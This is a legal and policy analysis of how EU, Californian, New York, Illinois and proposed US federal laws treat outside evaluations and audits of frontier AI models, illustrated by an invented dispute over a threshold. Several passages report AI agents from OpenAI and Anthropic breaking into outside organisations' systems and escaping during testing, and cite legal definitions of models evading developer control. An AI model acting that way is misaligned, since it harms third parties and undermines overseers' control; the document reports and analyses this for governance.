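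Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there is no clear consensus. Gori pointed out that the Act is product legislation, built around the moment when a product enters the market. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, the New York Times took a narrower view than the Commission and reported that the Act generally exempts testing before release.

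The Commission's reading fits the wording of Article 55 better, at least for a model the company intends to sell. But a duty to assess risk during development does not determine which enforcement measures are available at that stage. A company cannot withdraw or recall a model it has not released. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a provider can also say it has shut down the model in question and is now using another. Pandit suggested that regulators clarify which safeguards they could demand, such as cutting off a model's internet access until the company has fixed the problem.

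### Enforcement since August 2026

The EU's digital omnibus, a package of amendments to its digital laws, did not delay these powers. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment, to December 2027 and August 2028. The Commission's online text of the Act marks the omnibus's changes and shows none in Articles 91, 92, 93 or 101.

The Commission adopted the implementing regulation on 20 July, and it entered into force on 10 August, eight days after the powers began. The AI Office had few people to use these powers. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff at the end of July, and Uuk cites about 40 for its AI safety unit two months later. Mätzler reports that the Office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing.

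The Commission sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Providers of models with systemic risk also received questions about Article 55, including how they allow independent external testing. The requests went mainly to companies not already in informal contact with the AI Office, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. At that stage, the Commission would not confirm whether OpenAI or Anthropic had received a request.

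Both companies were under scrutiny because their AI agents had broken into outside organisations' systems during tests over the summer. On 11 September, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases and where necessary". By then ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, but there is no sign that it was doing so on the AI Office's behalf under Article 92.

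On the same day, outside researchers published an account of a May attack by OpenAI's agents on RubyGems, a repository of software packages. According to Soares, the Commission later acknowledged that OpenAI had not filed the incident report that the Act required. The AI Office relies heavily on companies to tell it when something has gone wrong.

Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the summary of that report in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the AI Office had sent both companies requests for information after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of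 how models are used.

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the AI Office could open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic that month, though the decision might slip into January (Faisal, 2026, *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*). Two days later, the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

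As of 6 December 2026, the Commission had not restricted, withdrawn or recalled any model, or announced an Article 92 evaluation or a fine under these powers. The cases it is preparing concern agents that escaped during testing, so they may clarify whether the Act covers unreleased models. They might not show whether the Commission would side with an outside evaluator against a developer that considers its model safe enough to release.

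## What does California's SB 53 require, and what does it leave to the developer?

California's SB 53 requires the largest AI developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it. When they release a new model, they must also disclose the extent to which outside evaluators helped assess it, but the law does not require them to use any. The developer sets its own risk thresholds, judges whether a model has crossed them and decides whether to release it, without needing state approval. But the state can seek a fine from a developer that breaks its own framework, so an outside finding may carry more weight if the developer has promised in its framework to act on it.

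### Who and what the law covers

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. The Assembly had passed it 59 to 7 and the Senate 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Its main part, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, begins at section 22757.10 of the state's Business and Professions Code. The enacted text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning by the developer. That threshold is ten times the EU's.

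Anyone who has trained such a model, or started to, is a "frontier developer". A "large frontier developer" also had, together with its affiliates, gross revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Only large developers have to publish a framework and disclose the role of outside evaluators. When Newsom signed the law, the San Francisco Public Press counted five companies above both limits: Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Meta, which has not signed the EU Code, therefore has to publish a framework in California.

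The Act defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing at least one of the following:

- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
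- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes risks from information that people can already find in a substantially similar form from a source other than another AI model of this kind. In the invented case, the developer might argue that its model only repeated what textbooks contain. The evaluator could reply that the comparison group had a search engine and did much worse, so the model must have added something. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing that September, similarly distinguishes a search engine, which might lead someone to information about deadly pathogens, from a frontier model, which can turn that information into guidance on making one.

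### Where outside assessment appears in the Act

The framework must describe how the developer "approaches" ten subjects. Four of them concern the path from a test result to a release:

- defining and assessing the thresholds that show whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk;
- applying safeguards based on the results of those assessments;
- reviewing the assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company;
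- using third parties to assess the risks and the safeguards.

The Act sets no minimum standard for any of these. A threshold may be a number, like the 20 percentage points in the invented case, or a phrase such as "significantly help". The developer must describe how it reviews assessments before deployment, but the Act does not specify which results should stop a release.

The second document is a transparency report, which the developer must publish before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. A large developer's report must summarise its catastrophic risk assessments under its framework, their results, "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved", and the other steps it took to follow the framework. The developer can put all this in the system card, the technical document that companies usually publish with a new model. Giving a model to an outsider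 mainly for evaluation does not count as deployment, so outsiders can test a model for months before the developer must publish the report.

Some risks arise before a model is released, when a company's own staff use it. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. These summaries are confidential and exempt from California's public records law, and they do not have to mention outside evaluators. The Office must review the incident reports that developers send it, but the Act does not require it to review these summaries and gives it no power to reject one or stop the internal use.

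### No duty to use an outside evaluator

A large developer may lawfully report that it used no outside evaluator, unless its framework promised otherwise. The Act requires the developer to report the extent of third parties' involvement, which can be zero, although the duty to describe "using third parties" could be read as assuming that the developer uses some. The Assembly committee also understood the bill as requiring developers to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage the risks. Legislators removed an explicit duty to hire outside auditors before they passed the bill, so it would be difficult to persuade a court that the Act implies a similar duty.

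SB 53 therefore requires only disclosure, the lowest level on the scale of legal weight, whereas signatories of the EU Code normally have to obtain an outside evaluation.

Even that disclosure may reveal little. The Act does not define a third-party evaluator or require one to be independent, and it sets no standard for access or time. A consultancy that spent two days with a heavily restricted version of the model could appear in the report as an outside evaluator. The developer may also redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe and justify the redaction as far as those concerns allow. As the San Francisco Public Press points out, the law gives the government no authority to review what the company has removed. The Act also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between the developer and a federal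 body, so a confidentiality clause in a testing agreement with CAISI might keep the results of those tests out of the report.

In the invented case, what the developer must disclose depends on whether the evaluator's trial was one of the assessments the framework provides for. If it was, the developer has to summarise the result, and leaving out the gap of 25 percentage points would be hard to defend. The developer could publish its own figure of 15 points alongside and explain why that figure excludes biology graduates. If the developer commissioned the trial separately, it could argue that it only has to tell the public that the evaluator was involved.

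Crossing a threshold does not by itself trigger a report to the state either. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, but the term mostly covers events in which somebody has already been harmed. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, unless this happens in an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour. KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, reported in July 2026 that the law excluded the kind of safety evaluation during which OpenAI's agents had escaped. The following month OpenAI asked the state to strengthen the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

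### What the state can enforce

A large developer is liable to a civil penalty if it:

- fails to publish or send a document that the Act requires, or produces one that does not comply;
- makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, how it manages that risk, or whether it follows its framework;
- fails to report a critical safety incident;
- fails to comply with its own framework.

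The penalty depends on how severe the violation is and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. Only the Attorney General can seek it, by suing the company. Smaller frontier developers have some of the same duties, but the penalty clause names only large ones.

The penalty is modest for the companies concerned. For a developer with $500 million in revenue, the minimum for a large developer, it would be 0.2% of a year's revenue, whereas the EU's cap for a company of that size is around 3%. The Act does not define what counts as a single violation, so a prosecutor might be able to multiply the penalty, for instance by counting each release separately. The Act has no procedure for ordering a developer to delay or withdraw a model. Other laws still apply, and in November 2026 the California Attorney General sued OpenAI over its cybersecurity incidents (California Attorney General's Office, *It's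 the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026).

Developers accused of misleading the public have a defence if they made the statement in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. The developer in the invented case could probably rely on this defence if it writes that its model is below the threshold, because it has an honest argument about who counts as a novice. The defence would be weaker if the developer wrote that an independent evaluator had tested the model and let readers assume that the evaluator agreed.

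The good-faith defence covers only statements. The Act has no such exception for a developer that breaks its framework, so a company that honestly misread its own rules could still owe a penalty, though presumably a smaller one.

### Can a developer's promise give an outside finding force?

Because a developer must comply with its own framework, the framework can indirectly give outside findings legal force. Suppose the framework in the invented case also promised that the company would not deploy a model without stronger safeguards once an independent evaluator found that it crossed a threshold. Releasing the model next month without those safeguards would break the framework, even if the company was right about biology graduates. The Attorney General would have to prove only that the evaluator made this finding and that the company released the model anyway. By making that promise, the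 company would have put itself on the top step of the scale, where release depends on the evaluator's finding.

Without such a promise, the Attorney General would have to prove that the model had crossed the threshold. A court would need to decide what "novices" means and whether the evaluator's result is clear enough. The evaluator's report would be important evidence, but it would not decide the case by itself. A judge could therefore make the final decision on whether the developer followed its framework, probably long after the release.

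Promises about procedure are easier to enforce. If a framework commits the company to outside testing before every major release, skipping the test is a violation, whatever the test would have found. If a signatory of the EU Code repeats its commitment to use external evaluators in its Californian framework, California's Attorney General can enforce that commitment.

Supporters of the bill valued this link between developers' commitments and penalties. The office of Senator Scott Wiener, the San Francisco Democrat who wrote the bill, said that SB 53 "codifies these voluntary commitments". Anthropic told the Assembly committee that without such a law, developers of increasingly powerful models could face growing incentives to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete.

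The main objection is that the developer writes its own promise. It can omit outside findings or promise only to "consider" them, and Stelling and colleagues found a lot of such wording in the frameworks they scored. Vague wording also helps a company defend itself if it is accused of breaking its promise. When a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking its framework in early 2026, the company replied that the group had misread "ambiguous" wording, Fortune (2026) reported.

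The developer can also change the promise. It must review its framework at least once a year, and if it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Nobody has to approve the change. In the invented case, the company could add a sentence stating that people with biology degrees are not novices. Read literally, the Act might let it adopt the sentence on 1 March, release the model on 2 March and publish the new framework on 31 March. A court might refuse to let a company rely on a rule that nobody outside had seen, and the transparency report due on 2 March would have to describe how the company had followed its framework. The company would avoid these problems by publishing the change before releasing the model.

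Making promises enforceable may also discourage companies from making them. Trade groups including the California Chamber of Commerce told the Assembly committee in July 2025 that if a better technique is available, a developer should not be "beholden" to the one in its published protocol. The argument is reasonable for technical methods, which change quickly, but a cautious lawyer could use it to remove any firm commitment to outside evaluators. The risk of public embarrassment discourages this, since the company must publish its justification for every material retreat, but the Act still makes it easier to avoid making a clear promise than to ignore one.

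If a developer ignores a finding, the only outsider who knows may be an evaluator who signed a confidentiality agreement. SB 53 protects whistleblowers only if they are employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Legislators removed contractors from the bill, so it doesn't protect outside red-teamers (people who attack a model to find its weaknesses) or auditors, as the Assembly committee acknowledged. An earlier version would have prohibited contracts that stop assessment firms from warning the Attorney General.

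An evaluator's finding could still matter in a private lawsuit. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* suggests that published safety policies could help judges and juries decide what counts as reasonable care. If a model later caused harm, a victim's lawyers could compare the company's framework with an evaluator's warning that the company had disregarded, provided they could obtain the evaluator's report. The prospect of such a lawsuit might worry a company more than a $1 million penalty.

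### How the audits disappeared

California came close to requiring outside audits twice. Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, passed the legislature in 2024. It would have made developers assess before deployment whether a model could cause critical harm, and would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk. From 1 January 2026, each developer would also have had to hire an independent auditor every year to check its compliance, and the Attorney General could have read the unredacted report on request, according to LegiPlex's *California 2023-2024 Regular Session*. To check compliance with the ban on unreasonable risk, an auditor might have had to assess the developer's own risk judgement.

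Newsom vetoed the bill. He objected mainly that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security, and that it was not based on an empirical analysis of how AI systems were developing. His main objections were not about the bill's audits. The expert group he then convened called third-party risk assessment "essential" in its June 2025 report.

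SB 53 did not require audits when it reached the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection in July 2025. The committee's analysis for that hearing, also titled *SB 53* (2025), records that Wiener agreed to add an audit requirement. From 2030, large developers would have had to hire an independent auditor every year and provide all the material reasonably necessary for the audit. The auditor would have reported whether the company had substantially complied with its safety protocol, as the bill then called the framework, and identified any passages too unclear to tell whether it had complied. The auditor could have flagged an undefined word such as "novices".

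The committee compared relying on self-assessment to letting students grade their own exams. It accepted that there were few AI auditors and chose 2030 to give the market four years to grow. Under the proposal, the auditor would have checked whether the company followed its protocol, but not whether the protocol kept risk acceptable. The Attorney General would have received only a high-level summary.

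The July text would also have required developers to publish the results of assessments by third parties they hired, how much access those third parties had before deployment, whether they were independent, and what limits the developer had placed on their work or on what they could disclose. Developers would also have had to explain why they were deploying the model, and to tell the Attorney General when a model first reached one of their thresholds.

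| | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 in July 2025 | SB 53 as enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026, of compliance with the law | Every year from 2030, of compliance with the developer's protocol | None |
| What the Attorney General sees of the audit | The unredacted report, on request | A high-level summary | Nothing, as there is no audit |
| Release decision | No release if the risk is unreasonable | The developer publishes its reasons | The developer describes how it reviews assessments |
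| Highest penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing power used for training, 30% for repeat violations | $1 million for a first violation of the most serious kind, then $10 million | $1 million per violation |

SB 53 lost its audit requirement at the end of August. The Assembly Appropriations Committee, which deliberates in secret, passed the bill on 29 August with amendments that weakened it, and Transformer reported the following week that the audits had been removed. Amendments on 5 September replaced the detailed disclosures about outside assessors with the single line on the extent of their involvement. The bill had changed so much that it had to return to the privacy committee, as the committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, explained at the hearing recorded in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025).

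The committee's September analysis lists the removal of the audits among several changes made "to address opposition concerns", without identifying who had objected to the audits or why. Wiener's communications director told the San Francisco Public Press that the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics had all taken part in discussions about the amendments. When the newspaper asked who had made individual edits and why, a spokesperson said the office was unable to answer.

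The most specific objection on record is the shortage of qualified auditors, which the committee had discussed in July. The shortage was a good reason to delay the audits, which the 2030 start date already did, but it does not explain why legislators removed them altogether.

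## Do New York and Illinois go further?

Illinois goes further than California on outside assessment, while New York barely does. From 2028, Illinois will require the largest developers to hire an independent auditor every year. New York legislators proposed a similar audit and passed a ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk, but the final law contains neither. In both states the developer still sets its own risk thresholds, judges whether a model has crossed them and decides whether to release it.

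Both laws borrow heavily from California's SB 53. They define a frontier model, a large developer and a catastrophic risk in nearly the same words, and require the same framework and transparency reports. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus that developers should have to publish and implement frameworks, and also cites bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. The states agree much less on whether an outsider should check that developers follow their frameworks.

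### How New York lost the audit and the ban

Senate Bill 6953-A, an early version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, contained both provisions. It would have banned a large developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage, through weapons of mass destruction or certain crimes committed by an AI model.

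The developer would also have had to hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with the section containing this ban. The auditor would therefore have had to consider the risk itself, including whether the developer should have released its models. The bill also required the developer's safety protocol to be specific enough for an outsider to tell easily whether the developer had followed it.

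Legislators removed the audit but kept the ban in the version they passed in June 2025, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025). Under that version, the Attorney General could have asked a court for an injunction, which might have stopped a release, and for penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Developers would also have had to record their tests in enough detail for third parties to repeat them. The Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) lists the ban first among the differences from California's law.

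Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025, only after agreeing with the legislature to change it. In her signing memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected to "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". The legislature replaced the whole text, and Hochul signed the new version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

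The replacement dropped the ban, the injunction and the duty to make tests repeatable. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that it also cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million and changed who counts as a large developer. The earlier bill covered companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models. The final law covers those with annual revenue above $500 million, so a start-up that spends heavily on training but has little revenue would escape most of the law's duties.

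Hochul's objection had some merit, because the bill never defined "unreasonable". But the final law relies on thresholds that developers write themselves, which can be just as vague.

### What New York's final law requires

The final text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* does not require an outside evaluation or audit. As in California, a large developer must disclose the extent to which it used outside evaluators and must comply with its own framework. A promise in that framework to act on an evaluator's finding would therefore be enforceable in New York too.

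California asks how the developer "approaches" its thresholds and other subjects, whereas New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. New York's Attorney General could therefore argue that a framework with an undefined key term is not detailed enough and breaks the law, even if the company followed the framework.

In another respect, New York's law is weaker than California's. The final version omits whistleblower protections, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The early version would have protected employees, as well as contractors who assessed risk, which might have included outside evaluators.

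### What New York's oversight office can do

New York has created the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) inside its Department of Financial Services to implement the law. DIGIT receives incident reports, which it must review, and, normally every three months, summaries of the risks from developers' internal use of their models. It may pass both kinds of document to other government bodies, and must consider sending them to the Attorney General. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests sharing them securely with other states through an existing platform for financial regulators.

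DIGIT does not automatically receive external evaluators' reports, but it can make rules to implement the Act and may consider additional reporting or publication requirements. It could perhaps use this power to make developers hand over existing reports from evaluators. A rule forcing developers to commission an evaluation would be harder to justify, because the power concerns information and the legislature deliberately left out audits.

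The law does not let DIGIT test a model, reject a framework or stop a release because of its risk. Large developers must, however, file a disclosure statement and pay a share of DIGIT's costs before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state. This resembles a licence, but the Act requires details such as the company's owners, addresses and contacts, and sets no safety test for accepting the statement. After a hearing, DIGIT can fine a company $1,000 for each day it fails to file.

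From 2028 DIGIT must also publish an annual report, which it can use to recommend changes to the law. In September 2026 Hochul announced DIGIT's first full-time employee, deputy director Marc Gilman, and said that the state could investigate safeguards such as an AI "kill switch" (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). DIGIT's rulemaking power probably doesn't allow it to require one.

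The Attorney General, Letitia James, enforces most of the law, including the duty to follow a framework. In November she announced a unit for AI cases and was still hiring for it, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). DIGIT had opened its registration portal a week earlier.

### Illinois makes an audit compulsory

MeriTalk reported that Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act passed the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5. Governor JB Pritzker signed it in early July 2026. The Act goes further than California's and New York's laws mainly by requiring an annual audit, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* likewise finds no equivalent in the other two states' laws.

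The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor begin on 1 January 2028. A large developer must hire a third-party auditor every year, starting on that date or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. The Act sets no deadline for finishing the audit, so the first reports may not appear until late 2028 or 2029.

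The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment must not depend on the result. The auditor must be competent and have experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. No state body accredits auditors.

The Act does not define "financial interest". It clearly rules out an auditor that owns shares in the developer, but may not rule out one that earns most of its income from the developer's fees. The Act also does not expressly stop a company from hiring the same firm to evaluate its models and to audit it. However, the auditor must disclose its staff's conflicts of interest in the report, where critics could see them unless the company redacts them.

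Auditors get access to all materials reasonably necessary for their work, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. The company can make them read these on its premises, forbid them to copy or take notes, and require confidentiality. These restrictions protect sensitive information, but they could make it hard for an auditor to check a long technical record properly.

### Does the auditor judge the risk?

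The Illinois auditor checks compliance and has no general mandate to decide whether a model is safe enough, so a company with very lenient thresholds could pass. The audit covers the section of the Act on frameworks, transparency reports, summaries of internal risk and misleading statements. The auditor must report whether the company has "substantially complied", explain any material deviations, recommend improvements and assess the company's internal controls.

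In practice, an auditor cannot always avoid judging the risk. If a framework forbids releasing a model that has crossed a threshold, the auditor may be unable to say whether the company complied without deciding whether the model crossed it. This is a threshold judgement, although the auditor makes it using the developer's definition and probably after the release. The section also prohibits materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so an auditor may have to compare a company's public assurances with its test results.

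How much an auditor checks will depend a lot on the framework. If the framework only commits the developer to "consider" test results before a release, the auditor could look for meeting minutes and stop there.

### Who sees the report, and what follows a bad one

The auditor gives the report to the developer, which has 30 days to publish a redacted copy and a high-level summary of the findings. The developer also sends the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency, and may redact material on the same grounds as in California.

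The two state bodies can request access to the report, but the developer may make the same redactions in the copy it gives them. California's vetoed SB 1047 would not have allowed this. The Illinois Act exempts unredacted reports held by the state from public records requests, so legislators evidently expected officials to obtain some of them, perhaps during a lawsuit.

An adverse finding has no automatic consequence. The company does not have to adopt the auditor's recommendations, correct the deviation or withdraw a model, and the Act does not require any official to read the report. The Attorney General can sue a company for breaking its framework, whether or not there has been an audit. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, and they also apply if the company fails to have the audit done.

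The audit therefore belongs on the second step of the scale of legal weight, where the developer must obtain an outside assessment. It mainly helps by producing evidence of violations. In California, the Attorney General may have to discover a violation from public documents, a whistleblower or a lawsuit, whereas in Illinois an auditor with access to the company's records must look for violations every year and describe the material ones in writing. A company that kept telling the public it had followed its framework after an adverse report would also find it harder to argue that it was acting in good faith.

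The Act lets a federal law replace these duties only if that law requires independent audits that are at least substantially equivalent. New York lets federal rules replace only its incident reporting.

### The invented case in both states

If the developer in the invented case released its model in New York in January 2027, the outcome would be much the same as in California, and the developer would go ahead. The Attorney General could use New York's requirement for detail to sue over the framework's failure to define "novices", but winning would not settle whose count was right.

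Under the bill that New York passed in 2025, a judge would instead have asked whether releasing the model created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and the developer's definition of a novice would not have decided the answer. The state might still have lost, because the bill attributed harm inflicted by another person, such as a terrorist using the model, to the developer only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor, the attack was foreseeable as a "probable consequence" and the developer could reasonably have prevented it. A gap of 25 percentage points on a harmless laboratory exercise would be weak proof that an attack was probable. The final law's definition of catastrophic risk omits these conditions, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes, but the final law has no ban to which this broader definition could apply.

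The result in Illinois differs from California's only once the audits begin. Suppose the developer releases the model there on 1 March 2028 and its auditor starts work in September. The auditor can read the framework, the evaluator's full report and the records of the decision to exclude biology graduates. Because the framework doesn't define "novices", the auditor might accept the developer's reading and recommend adding a definition. Or the auditor might decide that the word plainly includes recent graduates and report a material deviation, especially if the developer excluded them only after seeing the results.

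If the auditor delivers the report on 1 December, the company must publish its redacted version by 31 December, when the model will have been on the market for ten months. The public and the Attorney General would then probably learn about a dispute that in California could stay hidden.

| Decision | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the risk threshold | The developer | The developer |
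| Producing the evidence | The developer, with outside evaluators if it chooses | The same before release; a yearly auditor adds evidence about compliance from 2028 |
| The threshold judgement | The developer | The developer; the auditor may review it afterwards as a question of compliance |
| The release decision | The developer | The developer |

### Attempts to bring audits back in New York

Senator Andrew Gounardes, a sponsor of the RAISE Act, introduced a bill in the New York State Senate on 15 May 2026 that would restore a yearly outside check. It uses the term "third party verifier", but the verifier would mainly audit whether the company had complied with its framework. Unlike the audit in the early RAISE bill, this one would not cover a ban on unreasonable risk.

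The bill would fill several gaps in the Illinois law. The verifier would have to identify where the framework needs more clarity, check whether the company's redactions were lawful and report any public statements that contradicted its findings. It would publish its own summary instead of leaving that to the developer, and DIGIT and the Attorney General could inspect the unredacted report. From 2029, developers could hire only verifiers accredited by DIGIT. DIGIT could also bar a verifier's employees from joining a frontier developer for a period after they leave.

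A more ambitious proposal, the "RAISE Act 2.0", followed in the autumn. According to StateScoop's *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026), it would require audits by independent, state-licensed auditors, give regulators more authority to scrutinise how companies develop models and potentially limit the computing power they use.

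## Would licensed private verifiers take over the judgement?

Licensed private verifiers would take over part of the judgement if Congress passed a bill like the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026. The bill would require the largest developers to hire an independent verification organization (IVO), a private body licensed by the government, to judge whether their frameworks keep catastrophic risk acceptable. None of the state laws in California, New York and Illinois gives an outsider that task. The developer would still decide whether to release a model, unless the Secretary of Commerce stopped it with an emergency order.

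### Where the idea comes from

Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, and Gillian Hadfield proposed this division of work in a 2019 paper, *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*. The government would set the outcome it wanted and license private regulators, which would compete to find the best ways of reaching it. Companies would have to hire one of them. Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813 proposed a voluntary version in California in 2025. Its early text would have let the Attorney General designate private bodies to certify developers, and certified developers would have gained a defence in some lawsuits over harm caused by their models. A developer that failed to get a certificate would have lost only that defence.

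Supporters of the federal bills make much the same case. Fathom, which promotes independent verification, argues that the FRONTIER Act sets one public standard and lets licensed verifiers improve their methods, whereas writing a single method into law would freeze it. This argument has some force because tests for dangerous capabilities go out of date quickly.

### The June draft

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Great American AI Act in early June 2026 as a discussion draft, which invites comments before a bill is introduced. Obernolte had tried for months to find a Democrat who would support a bill overriding state AI laws, according to LawAI, a legal research group. Trahan wrote that the cyber capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos motivated her to support the draft.

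Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), an IVO would have audited a developer's compliance with the Act and assessed whether the developer's framework, governance, risk monitoring and safeguards were adequate. CAISI, which the draft would have established by statute, would have analysed the reports.

The draft reportedly required those reports at least twice a year and provided a way to ask a court to block a deployment. Under that design, an adverse report alone could not have stopped a release, and a judge would have made the final decision.

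Industry, civil society and labour groups opposed the draft, although the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) called it the best chance yet for significant federal action. According to Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, the co-chairs of a House commission on AI said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue".

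### Three tiers of developer

Seven weeks later, on 23 July, Obernolte, Trahan and four co-sponsors introduced the part of the draft on frontier models as a separate bill, H.R. 9925, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed it as pending there in September.

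The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into three tiers, and developers in each tier have all the duties of the tier below. The financial tests cover the previous 36 months and include affiliated companies.

| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | A transparency report for each new model; incident reports within 72 hours |
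| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | A published framework, a yearly compliance audit, registration, and regular summaries of the risks from internal use |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Ongoing assessment by a licensed IVO |

The spending test covers some companies that New York's law does not. A start-up that has spent $2 billion on training and earned $100 million in three years would count as large. But a laboratory with nothing to sell would fall outside both upper tiers however much it spent, because both also have a revenue test.

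A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, could raise these thresholds but not lower them. That could become a problem if developers learn to build dangerous models with less computing power.

### An audit for large developers

A large developer would have to hire an independent third party every year to report whether it had "substantially complied" with its own framework. This auditor would not need a licence. The audit clause closely follows the Illinois law, including its ban on payments that depend on the result.

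The federal audit could still have more serious consequences than the one in Illinois. The Under Secretary would have to set minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days of enactment, and might use them to make developers define words such as "novices". However, the sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary*, from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, describes this rulemaking power as narrow. A developer that broke its framework would face a penalty of up to $1 million per day of violation.

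The US Attorney General could also ask a court for an injunction to make the developer comply. If the framework forbade the release of a model above some threshold, the injunction might keep that model off the market. A judge would then have to decide whether the model had crossed the threshold, as in California, but would have an auditor's finding as evidence.

### A verification for the largest

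A very large developer would also need an IVO to judge whether its framework, governance, risk monitoring and safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The IVO would get timely access to staff, systems and unredacted records, and would have to describe any material limits on that access in its report. The assessment would cover models the company uses internally as well as those it releases.

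The duty would not apply to a developer already in the top tier until one year after the Under Secretary first licensed an IVO with room for a client, so it would never begin if nobody obtained a licence. If the licensing rules took the full 180 days that the bill allows, no developer would need an IVO until about 18 months after enactment.

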